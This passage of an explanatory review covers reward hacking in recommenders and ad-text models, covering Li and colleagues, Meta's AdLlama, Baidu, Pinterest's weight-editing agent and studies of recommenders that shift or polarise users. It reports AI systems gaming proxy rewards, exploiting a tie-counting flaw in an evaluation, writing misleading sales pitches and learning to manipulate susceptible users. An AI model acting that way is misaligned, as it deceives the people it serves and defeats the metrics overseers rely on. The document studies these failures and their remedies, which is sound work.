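| Item's average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Centred score | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
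| Standardised score | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

The random-reward control tested whether reinforcement learning narrows recommendations regardless of what it rewards. With random scores and otherwise the same set-up, the number of different items recommended barely changed, so the narrowing came from the content of the score. Training on the average alone narrowed recommendations to an extreme, with only 32 different items ranked first across 15,750 people.

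Varying the weight of the average gives more evidence. On the beauty data, doubling the weight left 358 items, keeping it normal left 837, and removing the average left 1,830. Correcting only the 1% of items with the highest averages closed 27% to 44% of the gap between the full and centred scores, depending on the dataset and how the model coded items. Li and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much of the original narrowing the average caused. The average probably has a strong effect because it pushes in the same direction for every user, which makes it easier to learn than thousands of individual tastes.

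A common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. Increasing it tenfold raised the number of items only from 837 to 847. Subtracting a penalty for popular items gave 1,377, still fewer than either correction did. Popularity explained only 38% of the variation in items' average scores on the beauty data and 67% on the sports data.

More variety is not necessarily better, since random recommendations would also be varied. But on the beauty data, accuracy fell for some users even though it was stable overall. Among people whose next item was moderately popular, the full score reduced the share of correct predictions from 3.46% to 3.15%. On the sports data, that share fell from 1.23% to 0.54%. Standardisation raised the shares to 4.01% and 1.49%, above their original levels.

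Both corrections also discard some useful information, because an item's average partly reflects real quality, and the man with the beard may want shampoo more than beard oil. On the beauty data, centring reduced overall accuracy by about three users in a thousand compared with the full score, a statistically significant loss, but it improved accuracy slightly on the sports data. When the model used a single symbol for each product instead of a code, both corrections improved accuracy on both datasets. All these tests used past choices, so a good recommendation counts as an error if the person happened to choose something else.

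### Earlier signs and a simpler reward

Two projects had problems with the same kind of reward a year earlier. Kong and colleagues used a collaborative-filtering model to score the products that MiniOneRec proposed. According to Li and colleagues, accuracy fell, and Kong's team suspected reward hacking. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025), which describes a system called ReRe, reports that the collaborative reward rose during training while accuracy declined. This is more direct evidence of hacking than Kuaishou's comparison, because it shows the proxy metric and a measure of the goal in the same run.

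Both teams chose a reward that doesn't use a learned score. Kong and colleagues give 1 for the product the person chose and 0 for any other, then subtract a penalty for each wrong answer, which is larger the more confident the model was in it. If the model's first three guesses are wrong and the fourth is right, the penalties for the wrong guesses are 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23, in that order.

This rule leaves no reward-model errors to exploit, but it treats every good alternative as a mistake. Even so, when Li and colleagues included it as a control, accuracy reached 8.76% on the beauty data and 4.95% on the sports data, better than any version in the table. The model trained with it ranked 1,659 and 788 different items first, fewer than with the standardised score but far more than with the full score. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this model also used a higher learning rate. Still,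 if the simple rule predicts choices at least as well as a learned reward, the learned reward may not be worth repairing.

### Ads written to win clicks

Newly written ad text has no click history either. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text and lets them choose among the versions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a language model for this tool, to write ads that get more clicks.

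Advertisers had already tested different texts for the same ad, with the same picture and audience. From these tests Meta built about 7 million pairs of human-written texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. A reward model r learned to predict the winner:

P(text A beats text B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

It picked the right text in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the labels were probably wrong too, because click counts vary by chance. A text with 2,000 views, the minimum, and a 3% click rate would get about 60 clicks, typically give or take about 8.

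Meta then trained AdLlama to maximise the predicted score, with a KL penalty and a length penalty, the latter because the model tended to write too much. The score kept rising, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. They monitored the training with a separate reward model built from different data, had people compare a small number of texts, and used a version of AdLlama from before the text got worse.

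The second reward model could catch errors caused by the particular ads in the first one's training data, but it would probably share any error common to all the data. If exaggerated claims attract clicks throughout Facebook, both models will reward exaggeration, because neither had any information about whether a claim was true.

The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers. Half used AdLlama and half used a model trained to imitate selected examples. AdLlama raised click-through rate by 6.7% (95% range roughly 0.7% to 13%), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they don't report sales. They acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for conversions, which are too rare to train on easily.

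The online retailer Alibaba tried to do without a separate reward model. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company showed several product titles to real users and trained on the titles that beat the human-written one. An early version won only 42.1% of its comparisons with human titles because the click data was noisy. Two equally good titles with a 3% click rate and 100 views each will get different numbers of clicks about five times in six, and the system would count one of them as the winner.

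Alibaba therefore ran every test twice in parallel, with different users. A title that won both times counted fully in training, while one that won only once counted half as much. Larger gains in click-through rate also counted for more. The final system raised click-through rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% compared with human-written titles. Training on real clicks avoids a reward model's errors, but the company has to show users many weak titles to collect those clicks.

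### What happens when conversions are the only business goal

In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese search company Baidu rewarded an ad-writing model for predicted conversions, adding one reward at a time to see what changed. Every model had a reward for correct length and format. The table gives the results after 150 training steps. Semantic quality covers whether the text is accurate, relevant and free of risky claims.

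| Rewards besides length and format | Predicted conversions per view | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Conversions and diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Conversions, diversity and semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The same, with some penalties on individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

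When Baidu rewarded an ad-writing model for predicted conversions, the predicted conversion rate more than tripled, but the ads became repetitive and less accurate or relevant. Adding a reward for diversity fixed the repetition, but semantic quality remained low. Once the model had to satisfy all the requirements, it lost about three quarters of the original gain in predicted conversions.

The lost gain could mean that the conversion model overrated unusual text, or that irrelevant and exaggerated ads really sold more. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations because Baidu tested only the complete system on live traffic. Wang and colleagues also measured diversity with the same formula they used as a reward. The result confirms that the training worked as designed, but a model that varied its wording just enough to satisfy the formula would score equally well.

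In live use, the complete system raised conversions per view by 9.19% compared with Baidu's older model. An intermediate model trained by imitation had raised them by 5.25%, so reinforcement learning and the other changes added a further 3.7% or so. The share of texts that passed Baidu's compliance screening rose from 82.7% to 94.0%. In a blind comparison of 300 pairs, people preferred the complete system's text in 49% of cases and the intermediate model's in 9%. Baidu was able to increase conversions and compliance together, but it had to reward both.

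### Simulated customers and false claims

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined the effects of rewarding a model for winning customers but not for accuracy. They had two open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities. Each customer read two pitches for the same product, commented on them and chose one.

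One training method used only the pitches that most customers preferred. The other also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. Afterwards, a separate model, GPT-4o, compared pitches for new products with the original descriptions to check for misrepresentation. A gain of 6.26 points means the trained model won 56.26% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Model and training | Gain in simulated choices | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
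|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | +6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | +5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | +0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | +0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou report in their summary a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. One method gained 6.26 points in sales and increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the other gained 5.93 points and increased it by 14.0%. The "sales" are choices made by a language model, not real purchases.

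The changes in misrepresentation are also small in absolute terms. With 1,024 test products, a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated the check for misrepresentation three times, but that doesn't show whether another round of training would give the same result. The link to sales is less clear because Qwen misrepresented products more often while gaining almost no customers.

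Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, by varying amounts, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In a similar experiment with social media posts, disinformation from Qwen rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with the second method, a much larger change, but disinformation from Llama fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's pitches from before and after it was trained on simulated customers' comments. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), people said the trained version would make them more likely to buy. This was close to the simulated result, so the simulated customers predicted people's stated preferences quite well. The experiment didn't test whether people preferred the false claims or just better writing.

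Baidu's ablations gave similar results, with accuracy and relevance falling when conversions were the only business reward. But this evidence also comes from models scoring other models' text. Meta measured clicks in its live test but did not report whether the ads became less truthful. Nobody has yet shown how much training for sales increases deception in a live market.

### Metrics kept out of training

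Meta and ReRe detected problems by comparing the reward with something that training did not maximise. In *Weight Coding*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied more extensive checks of this kind at Pinterest. Their AI agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, directly edited the internal numbers of trained recommenders and kept edits that improved a metric. For the image-search model, it evaluated over 2,000 edits and about 190,000 further candidates in automated searches. With that many attempts, some will score well by luck or by exploiting the test.

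The main metric was recall, the share of pins people had engaged with that the model placed in its top ten. The evaluation program ranked a pin by counting how many others had a strictly higher score, so if a model gave a thousand pins the same score, including the right one, the right one ranked first. Hou and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an edit that made the model's descriptions of pins collapse together. Recall rose from 62.6% to 63.9%, although the model could no longer tell pins apart. They added a second calculation that places tied pins ahead of the right one, so a model gains nothing by creating ties.

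The team also divided the data by date. The agent searched for edits on development days and tested promising ones on other days. Of the edits with large effects that it tested again, 23% helped on one day and hurt on another, and the team discarded them. On a third set of days, which played no part in the search, the average gain from the automated searches was 4.5 percentage points smaller than on the development days, but still positive.

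The final checks used measurements that the agent had not tried to improve. The best version raised recall by 15.0 points in Pinterest's standard evaluation and by 9.7 points with a different collection of pins. Recall also improved within the top thousand results. The number of different pins in users' top tens rose by 9% to 18%, and the share of very popular pins fell. A count like this would have exposed the narrowing in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the usual accuracy metric hardly changed.

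Pinterest then tested nine versions live, with about 10 million users in each group for roughly a week. Six came from the search for higher overall recall. People opened more of the pins that each of these six found, and they opened the pins they saw more often in versions with larger recall gains. But saves per user fell for five of the six, including the version with the best recall. When the team changed the target to saves, three new versions raised saves by 8.4% to 10.7%, while long visits to outside sites fell by 15% to 25%. The recall gains had held up on the held-out days, but that test could not show whether recall was the right goal.

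These figures cover only pins from the edited search model. Hou and colleagues warn that Pinterest's final ranker favoured those pins, which took views and engagement away from other sources. The gain for Pinterest as a whole would therefore be smaller.

Hou and colleagues also write that their checks can't rule out "adaptive overfitting", in which repeated choices gradually fit the model to the data meant to test it. The "KEEP ratchet" at NetEase is an example. The checks would also miss a bias present on every date, such as a bias against a kind of pin that Pinterest's existing models never show.

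## Experiments in which the recommender changes its users

Pinterest tested its edited models on pins that people had already engaged with, so those tests treated people's tastes as fixed. A recommender in daily use can also change tastes. It can get more clicks by finding what someone likes, or by making them easier to predict or engage. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Some of these changes are welcome, as when a good collision alarm leads drivers to brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

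### An example with two visits

Suppose a woman opens a news app twice and sees one article each time. She has a 30% chance of clicking on a plain news report and a 20% chance of clicking on an angry opinion piece. But seeing an angry piece makes her like them more, which raises her chance of clicking on the next one to 50%.

| First article | Expected clicks, first visit | Expected clicks, second visit (best choice) | Total |
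|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Angry piece | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A learner that counts only the next click picks the news report, while one that counts both visits equally picks the angry piece, which gets 0.10 fewer clicks on the first visit but 0.20 more on the second. If a future click counts γ times as much as a present one, the learner picks the angry piece whenever γ is above 0.5. It can learn to do this without any representation of taste, from data in which people who saw an angry piece first clicked more in total.

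A learner that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing from planning to change a user, but it can still change her. If the app happens to show the woman an angry piece, the learner will correctly predict a 50% chance that she clicks on the next one, and show her another. The degenerate loops that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied can develop this way, without planning.

### How selection brings the future back in

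Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners designed to ignore future rewards actually ignore them. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent that counts only the current reward should defect every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

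The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still learned only from its current reward. But in large populations the agents often ended up cooperating, because those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied. Comparing agents more frequently made this more likely.

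Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although the researchers had set the weight on future rewards to zero. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually earns 0 points when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the round before, and −0.5 when it defects, because it also defected the round before. Cooperating can then look about as good as defecting, even though defecting always earns half a point more in the current round.

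Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. By design, users became more interested in any topic they saw at the top of the page, and those who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training with 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training shifted interests more than ordinary training only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, and shifted them less below that level.

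The simulation assumes that articles change people, so it can show only that selection among recommenders increases the effect. Companies select in a similar way when they test several rankers and keep the one with the best retention. Each ranker in an A/B test usually serves its own group of users for weeks, so making those users easier to engage improves its results, even if every ranker in the test optimizes only for the next click.

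A possible remedy is *context swapping*, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Polarising people before pleasing them

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a learner whose objective explicitly includes future reward. They define a recommender as exploiting *user tampering* if it sometimes recommends something other than what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

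Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for either of the others. The other four users range from moderate left to strong right. Each article a partisan user is shown from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. For this effect, the paper cites research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own.

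They trained a Q-learning system with a weight of 0.999 on the next step's reward. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they had come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It matched the existing tastes of the centrist, whom no article could polarise. The pattern also held for partisan users who had not appeared in training.

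The recommender loses clicks in the middle stage but gains more later. Showing a strong-left user seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.1 clicks (7 × 0.30). If this raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the last 15 recommendations get 5.25 more clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, so the result shows that a standard learner can find and use such an effect. It doesn't show that real people respond this way. A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. They take this as a sign that a recommender can do well without tampering. But about a third of those random articles come from the side a partisan user opposes, so the alternative also polarised users somewhat, though only by accident.

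### Penalising a change of taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating before launch how a recommender will change its users' preferences. They train a model on logs of what people saw and chose. The model infers each person's current preferences and predicts how those preferences will change, so engineers can test a new recommender on simulated users.

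The training objective then scores each item that a user chooses in three ways:

score = r(item, current preferences) + ν₁ r(item, original preferences) + ν₂ r(item, natural preferences)

Here r is the engagement the item would get from someone with those preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. "Natural" preferences are the ones the person would have developed if the system had shown them random items. Suppose an angry article scores 0.9 on the woman's current preferences, 0.1 on her original ones and 0.2 on her natural ones. With both weights at 1, its total is 1.2. A news report that scores 0.5 on all three gets 1.5, so it ranks higher.

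Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes could shift in ways that made their choices more predictable. The table gives the average total per user.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate reward, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
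| Long-term reward, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Optimizing for long-term reward raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose had no value to them when judged by their original preferences. The immediate-reward recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. Adding the penalty to the long-term recommender reduced its engagement by about 30%.

The penalised recommender's high sum is weak evidence that the method works, because training maximised that sum. A harder test trained recommenders using only the learned model of users, since a real company can't observe preferences. Judged by the simulated users' true preferences, the recommender trained with the penalty scored 15.52, compared with 3.36 without it. The model's estimates were less reliable. It gave 8.91 to the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table, whose true score was 6.33, so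 an engineer relying on the estimate would have underestimated the problem.

### Leaving the changed preferences out of the calculation

A penalty works against any change of taste outside its baselines. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead try to make the system indifferent to such changes. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's preferences are an example. The objective then leaves out any reward that an action earns by changing the delicate part:

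value of action a = expected reward if the system does a, but preferences develop as they would have under a default action

With the woman's tastes held at their original level, showing her the angry piece first is worth at most 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 clicks, while the news report is still worth 0.60. The learner can still plan ahead in other ways, such as earning her loyalty with good recommendations. It can also respond if she develops a taste for angry pieces through a friend.

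Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger's news simulation 100 times with this objective. Preferences drifted less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because people in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing the incentive is enough only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure the quantity in the formula without further assumptions, so a company would need a trustworthy simulation of its users.

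### Which changes are legitimate?

Each of these baselines can lead to a bad judgment. A music service that introduces someone to jazz looks as suspect as a video service that draws someone into gambling if both are judged by the user's original preferences. Comparison with a random feed makes a taste for outrage look natural when the catalogue is full of outrage. A company could also freeze a model of the user's tastes and reward the recommender for satisfying those tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who later became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

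Asking users also doesn't settle whether the change is reward hacking. The woman who now enjoys angry pieces may sincerely approve of her feed, though she would have objected to it before. Someone first has to decide which of her two judgements is the true reward.

Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision, and argue that ranking people's political views may be unethical. This is the best argument for removing the incentive to change users' preferences instead of rewarding "better" ones. It applies more to a general news feed than to a children's reading app, which exists partly to change what children enjoy.

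Carroll and colleagues want a system that lets people's tastes change. They treat their baselines as a short list of changes that are probably safe, and accept that the penalty will also discourage some harmless ones. This seems reasonable for a first version, though a company would lose some engagement by using it.

### Evidence from real feeds

The simulations assume that recommendations change people. Academics and Meta staff jointly ran the largest direct tests of this assumption on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta could not block publication.

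*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that followed 23,377 users from late September to late December. Facebook showed the treatment group fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These posts made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly the difference between the 50th and 55th percentiles.

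In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first one for some Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The change did not significantly affect their polarisation or political knowledge over three months.

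*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some participants got three recommendations on the same side as that video and one on the other side, while others got two of each. The slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. They also raised viewing time by 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates and lowered it by 4.9 minutes in another.

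Liu and colleagues found that policy attitudes barely moved, with only isolated shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 towards the conservative end of a scale from 0 to 1, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, assigning some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no substantial effect on attitudes either. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and they say their results don't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups.

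Another field experiment did find an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) raised or lowered the amount of hostile partisan content in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, which changed how they felt about the other party. The results may differ because this experiment changed the ranking of hostile posts specifically, whereas the Facebook experiment reduced all posts from like-minded sources, and only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was political.

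### What short experiments can't settle

These results count against the claim that ranked feeds quickly radicalise most of their users, but they provide much less evidence about slow change. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month would reach 0.03 in three months, well below what Nyhan and colleagues could detect. At that rate, it would reach 1.2 in ten years, which is a very large change. The drift could instead stop after a few weeks or reverse when people see something else, and a three-month experiment can't distinguish these cases. Many participants had also used Facebook for years beforehand, and three months with a different feed may not undo the effects of those years.

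Milli and colleagues point out that the experiments also do not measure any effect that ranking has on people's attitudes by changing what others write, as Facebook's points formula may have done.

Averages can hide strong effects on a few people. If 2% of users moved by one standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on simulated users' approval learned to single out and manipulate susceptible users, even when they were only 2% of the total, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

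The simulated recommenders gained from changes in what people click on, which are not quite the same as changes in political attitudes. A person's clicks can become more predictable without any change in their opinion of either party.

### Longer horizons in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described training recommenders for long-term results as a growing trend. By 2026, Pinterest and Netflix were training recommenders on signs of long-term use, and AI agents at YouTube were testing changes to its recommender against metrics for the whole service.

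None of these companies has described a system that plans over months, as the simulated ones do. But each method rewards a recommendation partly for what people do later, regardless of whether the recommendation pleased them or changed them. YouTube's system is the closest to population-based training, since its agents choose among rankers based on their results with users. The election experiments tested the feeds of 2020, so they can't show what this kind of training does.

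A video or social media company could use Google's method for measuring ads blindness to test whether its recommender changes its users. It would give two groups of people different rankers for a year, one trained on immediate reward and the other on long-term reward, and then show both groups the same randomly chosen posts for a week. Any systematic difference in what the groups clicked on that week would reflect a change in the users. The company would learn the size and direction of the change, but would still have to decide whether it was good.
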